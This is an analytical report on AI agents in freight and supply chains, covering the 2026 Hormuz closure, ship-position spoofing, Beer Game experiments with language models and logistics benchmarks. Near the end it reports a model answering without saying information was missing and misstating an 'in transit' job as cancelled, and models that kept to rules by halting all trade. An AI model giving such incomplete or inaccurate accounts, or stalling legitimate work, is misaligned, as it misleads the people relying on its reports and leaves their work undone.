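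Attacks on shipping then increased. Gulf News' *Iran attacks on Gulf shipping rise* cites more than 30 reports in October, the highest monthly figure of the war, and at least 22 more by 22 November. According to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security advisories to merchant ships, counted about 32 crossings a day with American assistance in late November, compared with an average of 138 a day in 2025. About 218 commercial ships were stationary east of the strait, though some may not have been waiting to cross.

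At the start of December, the United States and Iran still gave opposite accounts of the strait's safety. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports that Washington called its escorted lanes open and safe, while Tehran said ships crossing without its permission were fair targets. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) put traffic visible to tracking systems at 6% of its pre-war level.

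Testers can use the nine months to see how a freight agent handles a sudden closure, a brief reopening, a second closure and a threat to one of the substitute routes. An agent could handle the first closure well and still go wrong in July by treating the reopening as permanent.

### When every router picks the same port

A route that suits one shipper can cause delays when hundreds choose it at once. Suppose a closure diverts 500 containers a day. The nearest open port can absorb 300 a day, and another port with plenty of room adds three days to the journey. On the first morning the near port has no queue, so every routing program picks it. If they all keep picking it, the backlog grows by 200 containers a day. After ten days, 2,000 containers are waiting, nearly seven days' work for the near port, and the other port has received none of the diverted containers.

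After four and a half days, a container arriving at the near port faces a queue of 900, which takes three days to clear. This wait cancels the near port's time advantage, and from then on the slower port is the faster choice. Programs with live queue data could switch at that point. Programs with week-old data keep choosing the near port until the wait there is close to eight days, then all switch at once. If the second port can also handle only 300 containers a day, a queue forms there while the first one clears.

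Each program in this example compares its own options correctly. Sending 300 containers to one port and 200 to the other from the start would avoid any queue, but no single shipper gains by volunteering for the longer journey. A vendor that advises many shippers could arrange the split, which is the best argument for having one large system instead of many small ones. However, the vendor would have to give some customers slower routes than others on the same morning and explain why. If it instead gives each customer the route that is best for that customer alone, its size makes the crowding worse.

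Tests on past data miss this crowding because recorded queues don't change with the agent's choices. A simulator can include the crowding only if it contains many routers that react to each other.

The real diversions did concentrate in a few places. Khor Fakkan accounted for 31% of all newly assigned final destinations over sixteen weeks, according to project44's brief. It gained 14,732 diverted shipments and lost 4,548 of its own to other ports as congestion grew. By the end of October, ships were waiting an average of 7.25 days there and 8.86 days at nearby Fujairah, according to figures from the forwarder Kuehne+Nagel cited in Blueconomy's *Hormuz, le alternative al mare soffrono*. Moving a container overland from the port to the Emirates' main hubs took 12 to 15 days instead of the usual five.

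This does not show that AI advice caused the queues. Few ports lie just outside the strait, and human planners would have chosen the same ones. MSC accounted for 59% of early diversions, so one carrier's decisions could explain much of the pattern. To show that software made the queues worse, a researcher would need to know which shippers used it and whether their cargo bunched together more than other shippers' cargo, but no such data are public.

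There were also signs of correction. The Emirates' share of diverted cargo fell from 42.6% in the first week to 33.1% in the fourth, while Saudi Arabia's rose from 4% to 15%. Shipping lines later redesigned their services. PortNews' *Oman's Duqm port liner connectivity jumps 213% after Hormuz closure* reports that an index of how well scheduled services connect each port rose 213% for Duqm, which is on the open ocean, and 188% for Khor Fakkan. The slower ports around the Gulf did eventually get ships, unlike the slower port in the invented example, which stands idle.

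Timing matters as much as distance in such choices. At Salalah, in southern Oman, imported containers spent 30.1 days in port in the first week and 36.6 in the fifth, but only 17.5 in the sixteenth. Navi Mumbai became slower over the same period, and by the sixteenth week containers spent longer there than at Salalah. An agent that ranked the two ports by their queues in April would have had the order wrong by June. A ship from East Asia spends weeks at sea, so the agent has to predict the queue on the day the container arrives, which depends on what other shippers do in the meantime.

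Queues also outlast the surge that caused them. If diversions in the invented example fall from 500 a day to 250, the near port's backlog shrinks by only 50 containers a day and takes 40 days to clear. The real figures for August fit this pattern. project44's *Hormuz diversions drop while port congestion hits new highs* (2026) reports a 14-week low of 2,721 weekly diversions and a 25.4-day wait at Navi Mumbai. An agent that took falling diversions as a sign of recovery would have sent goods to the port when congestion was at its worst.

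Crowding can also spread beyond the region. In April, S&P Global (2026) warned that simple rerouting was becoming less effective because extra traffic was reducing spare capacity at the Panama Canal and the Malacca Strait.

### False and missing ship positions

Routing software relies on ship positions. Most commercial ships get their position from satellite signals such as GPS and broadcast it through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system meant to prevent collisions. Tracking companies collect the broadcasts and use them to predict arrivals. If someone nearby transmits a stronger imitation of the satellite signal, the ship's receiver locks on to it, and the ship broadcasts a false position.

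Interference of this kind surged as soon as the war began. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* counted 655 cargo-carrying ships affected in the first days, 72 of them container ships, in 1,735 episodes that typically lasted three to four hours. *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*, from the maritime data company Windward, reports higher numbers, with nearly 1,100 ships affected in the first 24 hours and more than 1,650 on 7 March, in at least 30 clusters. Lloyd's List counted only 276 on the first day, and part of the gap may be because it included only cargo ships.

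Such counts call for some caution. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) notes that a strange track from a single ship doesn't prove interference, because a faulty sensor or two ships sharing an identity number can also produce one. The evidence is stronger when many ships in one area show the same displacement at once.

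*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) describes a detector built on this principle. The detector predicts each ship's next position from its speed and heading, then flags reports that are more than 5 km off, imply a speed above 60 knots, or place the ship on land. An episode counts only if at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window are implausible. The detector then looks for episodes that coincide across many ships. Applied to data from over 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025, it found 31 persistent trouble spots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of deliberate false signals. The Strait of Hormuz was one of them, more than a year before the war.

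False positions had therefore appeared there before 2026, but not in such numbers. Older examples were available to developers who wanted to test their arrival models. The detector needs half an hour, which would be too long for a ship's officer trying to avoid a collision but is not a serious problem for a freight agent with hours to decide.

Errors that look normal matter most for arrival times. A ship 400 nautical miles from port at 16 knots will arrive in 25 hours. DefenseMirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz* mentions a tanker that reported 102.2 knots near Jebel Ali, a speed that would cut the estimate to under four hours. Any sensible limit on speed would reject that reading. But if a false signal places the ship 160 nautical miles closer and leaves the speed at 16 knots, the estimate falls to 15 hours, and a shipper may send a lorry ten hours early with no warning of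 the error.

*Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes ships that appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait but were not. Analysts at the tracking company MarineTraffic caught the error by comparing the tracks with the ships' reported headings and simultaneous movements. Kpler, which analyses energy shipments, added filters for false crossings and incorrect port calls. Incorrect positions therefore reached the data that commercial users rely on. Nobody appears to have published how much they worsened arrival predictions, for container ships or any others.

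project44's agent has one useful protection, since it asks the carrier to confirm a missed connection before an analyst sees it. A false position would then cost an unnecessary message instead of a wrong booking, provided that the carrier checks its own loading records and doesn't answer from the same tracking feed.

The interference had eased by spring. In its 12 April advisory, JMIC (2026) described it as sporadic and localised, and said that AIS activity inside the Gulf had improved since mid-March.

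Later in the year, missing ship positions distorted traffic data more than false ones did. *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) explains that ships under American escort often switched off their transponders to avoid attack. In mid-November, a tracker based on AIS transponder signals put traffic at about 7% of normal, while UKMTO, the British agency that monitors shipping security in the region, estimated it at about 35% of pre-war levels. An agent that counted visible ships to judge whether the strait was open would have underestimated traffic by a factor of about five, though keeping containers out might still have been right, given the attacks.

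### Whether AI softened the crisis

In *The Cathedral, The Bazaar And The Hormuz Catastrophe That Never Came*, an opinion piece for the shipping news site gCaptain, ship's captain John Konrad (2026) suggests that AI helped to prevent the predicted famine and fuel rationing, which he observes had not reached the United States after three months of closure. He says small tanker owners used AI to do in a few hours the research that used to take a team of analysts a week, which let them price voyages and test routes that were new to them.

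Cheap research could well help an owner with three ships more than a large company that already employs analysts. But Konrad describes people who used AI to study their options, not agents that rerouted freight. He says many owners did ask a chatbot to reroute their ships and then laughed at the answer, while container lines made their decisions centrally with their own experts. He does not say how many owners used the tools or compare their voyages with anyone else's.

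Other causes could explain the full shelves in Ohio, which one would expect with or without AI. Konrad himself notes that markets found ways around closed waterways in 1956 and the 1980s using telex and telephone. A pipeline carries about 1.8 million barrels of oil a day to Fujairah, outside the strait, according to EnterpriseAM. The Gulf accounts for only 2% to 3% of the world's container volume, as FreightWaves reports, so most American shops never depended on it for their stock.

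Container shippers also had a worse year than Konrad's argument suggests. In November, DHL's *Ocean Freight Market Update* (2026) reported that port congestion was tying up more than 10% of the world's container fleet and that freight rates were still more than double those of a year earlier. The closure of Hormuz was not the only cause. These figures make it hard to read the record as a success for smarter routing, but they don't refute Konrad, because conditions might have been worse without AI.

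No public independent measurement exists of how any freight agent performed during the closure. project44's briefs track diversions and waiting times, not its agent's recommendations, and C.H. Robinson's figures describe how much work its software does. The available evidence therefore can't establish whether agents helped or failed. The evidence from retail in 2020 is slightly better, since it includes a few reported failures and one company's falling metric.

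A useful trial would randomly assign similar shipments to analysts with or without the agent, then compare arrival dates, total cost and how many missed connections each group caught or overlooked. It would have to cover many ports and weeks, because delays to containers in the same queue are not independent. It would also have to check whether other shipments were delayed, since the agent may speed up its own shipments only by pushing others back in the queue. project44 says its agent records every message to a carrier and every recommendation, so the company already has part of the data needed.

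## Language-model agents in the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain

Researchers can run AI agents through the same weeks of a simulated supply chain many times, which they can't do in a real crisis. A common test is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s.

Four players run a beer supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player receives a delivery, gets an order from the player below, ships what it can and decides how much to order from the player above. The factory decides how much to produce. The players all try to keep the chain's total cost low, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

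*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tells its players that an order takes one week to reach the supplier and that the goods arrive two weeks after shipping. Holding a case of beer costs 0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs 1.00.

In the standard pattern, customer demand changes only once, from four units a week to eight after the fourth week (*Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction*, 2022). People still tend to produce huge swings in orders. The retailer's stock falls, so the retailer orders more than eight units to refill it. The wholesaler therefore sees a larger increase than the real one, adds a margin, and passes on an even larger increase. Many players also forget goods they have already ordered and order them again, and some weeks later everything arrives at once.

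These growing swings are the bullwhip effect. Researchers measure it by dividing the variance of a player's orders by the variance of the orders that player receives. A ratio above 1 means the player amplifies the swings, and the ratios multiply along the chain. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) simulated a four-tier semiconductor chain without language models and found a ratio of 1.12 at the first tier and 37.56 at the fourth. The variance of orders at the top was 838 times that of customer demand.

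### Average costs and worst runs

Long and colleagues gave all four jobs to language models. Each week, an agent reads a short text listing its stock, its backlog (the cases it still owes), the incoming order, its last order and its last delivery, and replies with the number of cases to order. The team first reported the work in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article that stressed average cost. For the 2026 paper, the team measured how much the results vary under identical conditions by playing the game 30 times for each model with the same demand, rules and instructions.

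Over 25 weeks, the models did as follows without extra help. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |

A company that budgeted for GPT-5 mini's average cost could have paid more than twice that amount, even with no change in the market.

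The length of the game matters too, because a test that stops at week 20 misses much of the cost. Over 20 weeks, GPT-5 mini's mean cost was only 2,142. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the average weekly cost was about 107 in the first 20 weeks and about 357 in the last five. Some of the students who played the game for comparison did no better. One team's listed cost was 4,732.50 at 20 weeks and 14,755 at 25.

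A low coefficient of variation can also be misleading, because a high mean cost lowers it. Over the same 20 weeks, the older GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini had similar standard deviations in cost, 891 and 906, but their coefficients of variation were 13% and 42%. GPT-4o mini's coefficient was lower because its costs were consistently high, with a mean of 7,093.

Long and colleagues conclude that the model's capability matters most. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut supply-chain costs by 70%, and costs were 82% lower with Llama 4 Maverick than with Llama 3.3 70B. The Qwen results fit this conclusion badly. Qwen-3 4B is tiny by current standards, with about four billion parameters, yet its costs were less than half those of GPT-5 mini. (An appendix table of the 20-week results lists Qwen2.5 3B instead, so it is not certain which model played those games.) Skill at this game is evidently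 only loosely related to general ability.

Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 could not reliably play the game. According to the Harvard Business Review version, they failed to give their decision in the required format more than a quarter of the time. The 2026 paper describes the same failures as violations of basic ordering rules, which sounds more serious. Software can catch a badly formatted reply and ask again, but a well-formatted order for 500 cases goes through. The models rank differently in other games. In *LLM-Based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026), DeepSeek was the most consistent, followed by Qwen and Llama.

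### The comparison with students

The claim that drew the most attention is that AI agents cut costs by up to 67% compared with human teams. Those teams, made up of more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates, had an average cost of 3,207 over 20 weeks. Long and colleagues refer to 12 cohorts, but their appendix lists results for 12 teams from two sessions, in April 2024 and April 2025. They excluded one team, whose cost was 208,920, as an anomaly.

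Four of the other 11 student teams did very badly, so the average of the 11 is a poor guide to a typical team. The median team's cost was 1,735, lower than GPT-5 mini's unaided 2,142. The best set-up behind the 67% claim, Llama 4 Maverick with a spending limit and shared demand data, had a cost of 1,063. Four of the 11 student teams had lower costs than that. Measured against the median team, the saving falls from 67% to 39%.

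The comparison for the 25-week game uses only six human teams. Their listed costs average 6,239, although the paper gives the average as 6,739. The paper also says that the agents can exceed "human experts", but the comparison can't establish this because the human players were a class of undergraduates.

The students were even less consistent than the software, with a standard deviation of about 93% of the mean across the 11 teams. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that language-model agents reproduced the bullwhip effect, but with much lower order variance than people in earlier studies. In company research from Happily Labs (2026), by contrast, the AI agents' largest orders grew at each step away from the customer, while human orders barely grew. Customer demand in these 36-week games never exceeded eight. The four AI teams' costs ranged from 4,787 to 7,160. The human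 groups in these comparisons differ too much to conclude yet whether people or agents generally perform better.

Much of the spread among students probably reflects skill, so a firm can find out who plans well and keep them. A firm can't do this with GPT-5 mini, because its good and bad runs came from the same model with the same instructions.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares a player's orders in different weeks of one game. Long and colleagues define a second effect, agent bullwhip, by comparing the same week across repeated games. If q is the order that tier k places in week t of run r, the measure is

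Ψₖ(t) = Varᵣ(qₖ,ₜ) / Varᵣ(qₖ₋₁,ₜ)

where Varᵣ is the variance across runs and tier k − 1 is the next player down towards the customer. A value above 1 means that decisions become less repeatable further up the chain.

Suppose the retailer's order in week 15 has a standard deviation of two cases across runs, so its variance is 4. If the ratio is 2 at each of the three links, the variance of the factory's order is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large, or 32. The factory's order then has a standard deviation of nearly six cases, even though customer demand is the same in every run.

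Variation between runs can also grow over time, so that an agent's orders differ more in week 16 than they did in week 15. If the retailer orders eight cases in one run and ten in another, the two extra cases change its stock, and the text the agent reads the next week contains different numbers. The agent then responds to slightly different information in each run, and the runs drift further apart.

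To separate this from the ordinary effect, Long and colleagues split the variance of an order in two:

Var(q) = Var_D(E[q | D]) + E_D[Var(q | D)]

D is the whole series of customer demand. The first term measures how much the average order changes when that series changes. The second measures how much the order still varies when the series is the same.

Customer demand was identical in all 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, so the first term was zero and any spread between runs had to come from the agents. In week 15, there was hardly any spread at the retailer, more at the wholesaler, and a large amount at the distributor and factory. The second term is therefore present even when demand does not vary between runs, and better demand forecasts would not remove it.

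The paper also derives how fast such errors grow. It assumes that each player forecasts by exponential smoothing with a weight λ on the latest order, then orders up to a target of θ times the forecast, plus a random error. Under these assumptions each tier multiplies the variance it receives by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With a weight of 0.2 and a target of three weeks' demand, Γ is 2.6. The variance from an error at the retailer grows by a factor of at least 2.6³, or about 17.6, by the time it reaches the factory. The wholesaler, distributor and factory add errors of their own, so if all four are equally erratic, the variance of the factory's orders is at least about 28 times that of the retailer's.

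Long and colleagues call this risk inherent in any chain of agents that coordinate through delayed information, but their proof covers only players who forecast from recent orders and adjust their stock targets to match. If players barely adjust their targets, θλ is close to zero and Γ is close to 1, so they hardly magnify the errors they receive. The variance still grows, because every player adds errors of its own, but much more slowly. With four equally erratic players, the variance of the factory's orders is then about four times that of the retailer's. The proof also treats the four players' errors as independent. That is doubtful when the same model plays every role, because a text that causes an error in one copy may cause errors in the others in the same week.

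### Votes, spending limits and shared data

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for each order, but the runs still differed greatly and the extreme orders persisted.

They attribute this to the model having no stable ordering policy and making systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring goods in transit. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. Shared mistakes explain the high costs but not the differences between runs, because if voting always produced the same wrong order quantity, all 30 runs would be identical.

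A fuller explanation is that the answers are spread over several numbers, with none clearly the most common. Suppose the model answers "8" 35% of the time and "16" 34% of the time, with the rest scattered. Even with 100 answers, the vote would be almost as likely to pick 16 as 8, so it could pick different numbers in different runs, and the chain would amplify the difference. Taking the median of the answers might work better than taking the most frequent one.

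A spending limit was more effective. Each agent received a fixed budget and could not order more than it could pay for. The limit cut mean cost over 20 weeks by a quarter for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama's coefficient of variation also fell, from 46% to 37%. The limit prevents a single excessive order from disrupting every player further up the chain, but it doesn't improve the agent's judgment. The small Qwen model saved only 3%, perhaps because its orders seldom reached the limit.

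The same limit could do harm in a real surge. Suppose it allows 12 cases a week, which is plenty when demand is eight. If demand rises to 16, then once its stock is gone, the player falls four cases further behind every week and has a backlog of 80 cases after 20 weeks. Shoppers caused surges of this kind in spring 2020. A limit that a manager can raise quickly would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to judge within days whether the agent is ordering too much or demand has really risen.

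Long and colleagues also tested the effect of sharing information by adding an orchestrator, an agent that sees the whole chain and passes on chosen information but makes no decisions. When it told every player the current week's customer demand, mean costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 mini's results vary so much between runs that its 18% reduction could be due to chance.

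More information did not always help. When the orchestrator added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of volatility, GPT-4o mini's saving rose to 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Data on stock and on goods in the pipeline brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. By contrast, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarises a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which shared stock data reduced the effect among human players but did not eliminate it.

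The paper attributes the poor results to distraction but does not test that explanation. A more specific possible cause is that agents treat the single step in demand as continuing volatility. For example, a five-week history that spans the step might be 4, 4, 4, 8, 8. An analysis of those figures would show volatile demand, and the textbook response to volatility is to hold more safety stock. But demand stays at eight after the step, so an agent that responds this way orders too much.

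The wording of the goal also mattered. Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 44%. Their table shows that the same change raised GPT-5 mini's cost by 22% and the small Qwen model's by 70%, which contradicts their description of the effect on advanced models as negligible. A company that changes its model but keeps its old instructions therefore risks worse results, because the same wording can help one model and harm another.

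### Training an agent on simulated weeks

Voting did not steady the agents, so the team trained the model further using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task.

Each training step begins with a set of complete games in which copies of one model play all four roles. Customer demand is random and comes in two versions. In one, weekly demand follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent purchases, with an average for each game between 5 and 20 cases. In the other, weekly demand follows a bell curve with an average between 8 and 20, cut off at 0 and 50.

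The program then adds up each game's costs, subtracts the total from the group's average, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four games cost 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400, the average is 1,100 and the standard deviation is about 224, so the cheapest game scores +1.34 and the most expensive −1.34. The program can also score each order by the costs from that week onwards, so that a good order in week 12 isn't penalized for the earlier costs of a bad one in week 3.

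Finally, the program adjusts the model to make orders from lower-cost games more likely and orders from higher-cost games less likely. A penalty keeps the model from differing too much from its original form. After many such steps, four copies of the model run the chain, each receiving information only about its own stock and its neighbours' orders and shipments.

For Qwen-3 4B, training cut the mean cost over 25 weeks from 1,585 to 952 and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 13%. The cost of the worst of 30 runs fell from 2,847 to 1,353. After training, even the worst run cost less than the 1,582.50 incurred by the best of the six student teams. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the 67% claim because it doesn't depend on which average is used for the students.

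The results don't rule out rare failures. None of the thirty runs had a cost above 1,353, but at 95% confidence, such costs could still occur in nearly one run in ten. Long and colleagues also count it as a success that no order reached 100 cases. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, so orders below 100 cases could still be up to twelve times demand.

Training agents on the chain's total cost requires someone to know that cost. This is reasonable within one company, but retailers and factories usually belong to different firms, which seldom show each other their costs. The method also allows a reward that covers only an agent's own costs, but the agent may then save money by pushing shortages or surplus stock on to its neighbours, as a shipper does when it books the last slots at an uncongested port.

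### A rule that copies the last order

The team put a live version of the game online in August 2025, according to *Can GenAI agents manage a supply chain?* (2025), a post on a forum for operations researchers. Demand Driven Tech, a vendor of planning methods, published a critical reply, *Generative AI Beaten by Basic Rules*. The company calls the agents' results disappointing, even with shared demand information and an orchestrator, and argues that simple principles known for decades control the bullwhip effect well. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but some arithmetic on the game supports it.

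Suppose each player starts with 12 cases in stock and four at every stage of the pipeline, as in the laboratory version that *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* describes. Suppose also that each player orders exactly what its customer has just ordered. When demand rises from four to eight cases a week, the retailer's stock falls by four cases a week for three weeks, reaching zero just as the larger deliveries arrive. The same happens to each of the other players, a week after it happens to their customer.

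Under this simple rule, no player ever has a backlog. With the costs and delays in the agents' instructions, the whole chain's costs total 156 over 20 weeks, and it has none after that. If orders took two weeks instead of one to reach the supplier, every player would run short and the total would rise to about 470, which is still less than the best 20-week totals recorded for a student team (695.50) and an AI set-up (652). The exact figures depend on the starting stock, but the rule does at least as well as any of the language models.

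This rule would be unsuitable for a real warehouse because it never refills its stock. If one delivery of eight cases is lost, the retailer owes its customers eight cases for the rest of the game. If the delay grows by a week, the shortage is also permanent. The rule does well only because demand changes once, by an amount that the starting stock happens to cover.

A low cost on the standard pattern is therefore weak evidence of how a policy would handle other patterns. The small Qwen model may have done so well without training because it tended to repeat the number it was shown, which would come close to the copying rule. Researchers could check this against the recorded orders.

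Long and colleagues compare their agents mainly with students and with other language models. A comparison with a well-set stock formula would be more useful to a company, because most companies would be replacing such a formula. Exact solutions exist, though *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* notes that they require every player to act rationally and consistently. The better models may find a stock formula for themselves. The earlier article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, reports that the newer reasoning models often used the order-up-to rule, the kind Alibaba's network follows, while older models often could not give a coherent reason for their orders.

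### Late deliveries, lost suppliers and false stock counts

The Harvard Business Review article claims that the agents can "anticipate bottlenecks" and adjust their strategies in real time, and it recommends them for a world of black-swan events and geopolitical shocks. The experiments don't support this, because the only disturbance in the standard test is a step in customer demand from four to eight cases.

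The trained agent handled a lasting change in demand halfway through a game, which it had never encountered in training because average demand stayed constant within each training game. But the individual numbers were familiar. If average demand is six, about one week in ten brings exactly eight purchases. The agent faced an unusual sequence of ordinary weeks, which is much easier to handle than a week unlike any in its training.

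None of the reported tests lengthens delivery times, removes a supplier or gives an agent false data. Late deliveries may be the most serious omission, because delay turns small mistakes into large ones. For example, a player who is short of eight cases and, like many people and models, doesn't count what is already on order will order eight more every week until the first eight arrive. The player ends up with 24 cases if delivery takes three weeks and 48 if it takes six.

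The agents' instructions state that shipping takes two weeks. In a crisis like the Hormuz closure, that figure would be wrong within days. If someone updated it, a model that hadn't been trained on the game might adjust its orders sensibly. A model trained only with the two-week delay may have learned to order as if that delay always applied, whatever the instructions say. An obvious remedy would be to train on random delays as well as random demand, which would need no new method.

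The Beer Game can't realistically test the loss of a supplier. Each player has one supplier and decides only how much to order. An agent can't switch to another brewery, pay for faster transport or ask the distributor why nothing has arrived. Success in the game shows that an agent can restrain its orders during a shortage, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the agent can reroute supplies.

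False data would be easy to add to the game. Suppose the stock count sticks at 12 cases while the warehouse is empty. A stock formula would use the 12 and order too little. A language model could detect the contradiction between 12 cases in stock and a growing backlog, and order as if the count were wrong. If agents can do this reliably, they would have an advantage over the formula, and 30 runs with one falsified number would give early evidence of whether they can.

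The 2026 paper is more cautious about leaving crises to agents. It predicts that agents will take over routine ordering, freeing human managers for other tasks, including "navigating major disruptions".

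## Language-model agents tested on logistics procedures and simulated shocks

In *SupChain-Bench*, Guan, Liu and Cao (2026) tested how well language models can find out where an order is and why it stopped, using a simulated version of an online retailer's order database. Somebody has to do this first when a real order goes wrong, but the Beer Game doesn't test it because players only name a quantity each week.

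### Tracing an order with and without a procedure

The database has three layers. A customer's order can split into several fulfilment orders, and each of those can split into warehouse jobs for picking, packing and dispatch. Other tables hold error codes and the reasons for cancellations. One question is why a cancelled order has parcels that have already arrived. The model has eight read-only lookup tools to answer it.

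The written operating procedure is to list every fulfilment order and warehouse job for the customer's order, then check the status of each fulfilment order. If the status is "cancelled", the model should look up who cancelled and why. If the status is "error", it should fetch the reason. It should then check each warehouse job. The model receives this procedure in one condition, and only the question and tool descriptions in the other. The score depends on whether the model retrieves the same information as a script that ran the procedure beforehand.

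Guan and colleagues tested 19 models. They don't state the number of lookup tasks, but most of their percentages fit a total of 98. Short tasks take fewer than 15 steps and long ones more than 25. These are the success rates, in per cent, for four of the models:

| Model | No procedure: all tasks | Short | Long | With procedure: all tasks | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.7 | 54.5 | 14.3 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
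| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.2 | 18.2 | 14.3 | 37.6 | 45.5 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.2 | 18.2 | 11.4 | 33.6 | 50.0 | 11.4 |

Without the procedure, GPT-5's results are roughly what small, independent errors at each step would produce. A model that gets each step right 94% of the time would complete ten steps in 54% of cases and thirty in 16%. GPT-5 did better than this on the middle group, succeeding 47% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of about 29% for twenty steps. With the procedure, its success rate didn't fall as tasks got longer, so small errors at each step can't be the main cause of its remaining failures. Guan and colleagues trace most of those on the longer tasks to facts that GPT-5 found but left out when it assembled the answer.

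Other models often stopped before the end of the procedure. With the procedure, DeepSeek-V3 gained 32 points on short tasks but nothing on long ones, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than without it. Logistics knowledge helped little. On a separate set of 435 questions about supply-chain practice, GPT-4.1 scored highest without reference material, at 69%, but it completed only 12% of the lookup tasks without the procedure.

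The published traces include errors that could mislead readers of the model's answers. In one, the model misnamed an input, the tool returned an error message identifying the mistake, and the model gave up and answered without mentioning that the information was missing. In another, a tool returned "in transit" for a warehouse job and the model reported the job as cancelled. A clerk who trusted that answer might send the goods a second time.

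Every question in the test has a procedure that the model can't see, so GPT-5's 35.7% is not an estimate of its score in an event for which no procedure exists. A model that answers a question sensibly after five lookups may fail because the script made twenty. Part of the gap therefore measures how closely the model matches the script's thoroughness.

Guan and colleagues also tried a method that needs no written procedure. The model makes five separate attempts, alternating between reasoning and calling tools, and the most common answer is used. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 26.5% to 75.5%, more than double the 34.7% it achieved with the written procedure. Even a single attempt, limited to ten rounds of reasoning and action, reached 70.4%. Claude could evidently work out most of the procedure from the tools once the method made it keep working.

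This is encouraging for unfamiliar events that the existing tools can handle, but the Hormuz closure meant that goods needed a new destination. An agent with these eight tools could have reported the status of every stuck container but had no way to choose another port. A useful extension would measure how often a model detects that a step in its given procedure no longer works. The models tested here are at least a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

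### Rehearsing an export ban before acting

*From Topology to Trajectory* (Luo, 2026) places an agent in Semi-Sim, a simulated semiconductor supply chain where its decisions have consequences. Seven supply links connect six organisations, including the chip manufacturer TSMC and its equipment supplier ASML. Over 30 steps, a language model generates shocks such as export bans and manufacturing sanctions, and the agent responds by, for example, changing how much to buy.

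Luo's system, ReflectiChain, tries out each action in a world model, a program that predicts how the supply chain will respond. At each step it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes three actions.
2. A second language model gives each action a score s, from 0 to 100, for compliance with the rules.
3. The world model predicts each action's reward, r.
4. The system carries out the action with the highest value of αs + βr, where α and β are weights.
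5. After three steps, another language model scores the past actions again, now knowing what followed, and the system retrains the proposing model to favour those that turned out well.

The fifth step deals with delay. A cheap contract can look like a good decision until a tariff arrives some months later.

In Luo's worked example, an export ban takes effect and the compliance checker gives all three proposals the same score, 85. The world model predicts that one of them would lose money and make stock pile up, so the system chooses another. Engineers can similarly use a plant simulation to check an agent's proposed fix for a fault.

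Luo measures profit as the total cash that all six organisations hold at the end. Compliance is the average of their scores for obeying trade controls. The two can conflict, because the simulator pays extra cash to an organisation that breaks the rules. Risk spreads along the supply links according to

Rᵢ(t+1) = (1 − γ)Rᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ max(0, Rⱼ(t) − τ)

Here Rᵢ is the risk at organisation i, γ is the share of that risk that fades at each step, wⱼᵢ is the organisation's dependence on supplier j, and τ is the level above which a supplier's risk spreads to its customers. With γ = 0.2, τ = 30 and a dependence of 0.5, a manufacturer with a risk of 20 whose only supplier has a risk of 80 will have a risk of 16 + 25 = 41 at the next step.

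Luo compares ReflectiChain with two small language models acting alone and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Measure | PPO | Qwen2.5-7B | InternLM2.5-7B | ReflectiChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cash | 0 | 410,125 | 547,650 | 894,320 |
| Compliance (out of 100) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 95.4 |
| Average risk | 100 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 35.2 |
| Operability | 0% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 88.5% |

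The plain language models obeyed every rule mainly by halting trade. Doing nothing is a plausible failure in a real crisis, and a compliance score alone would not have revealed it.

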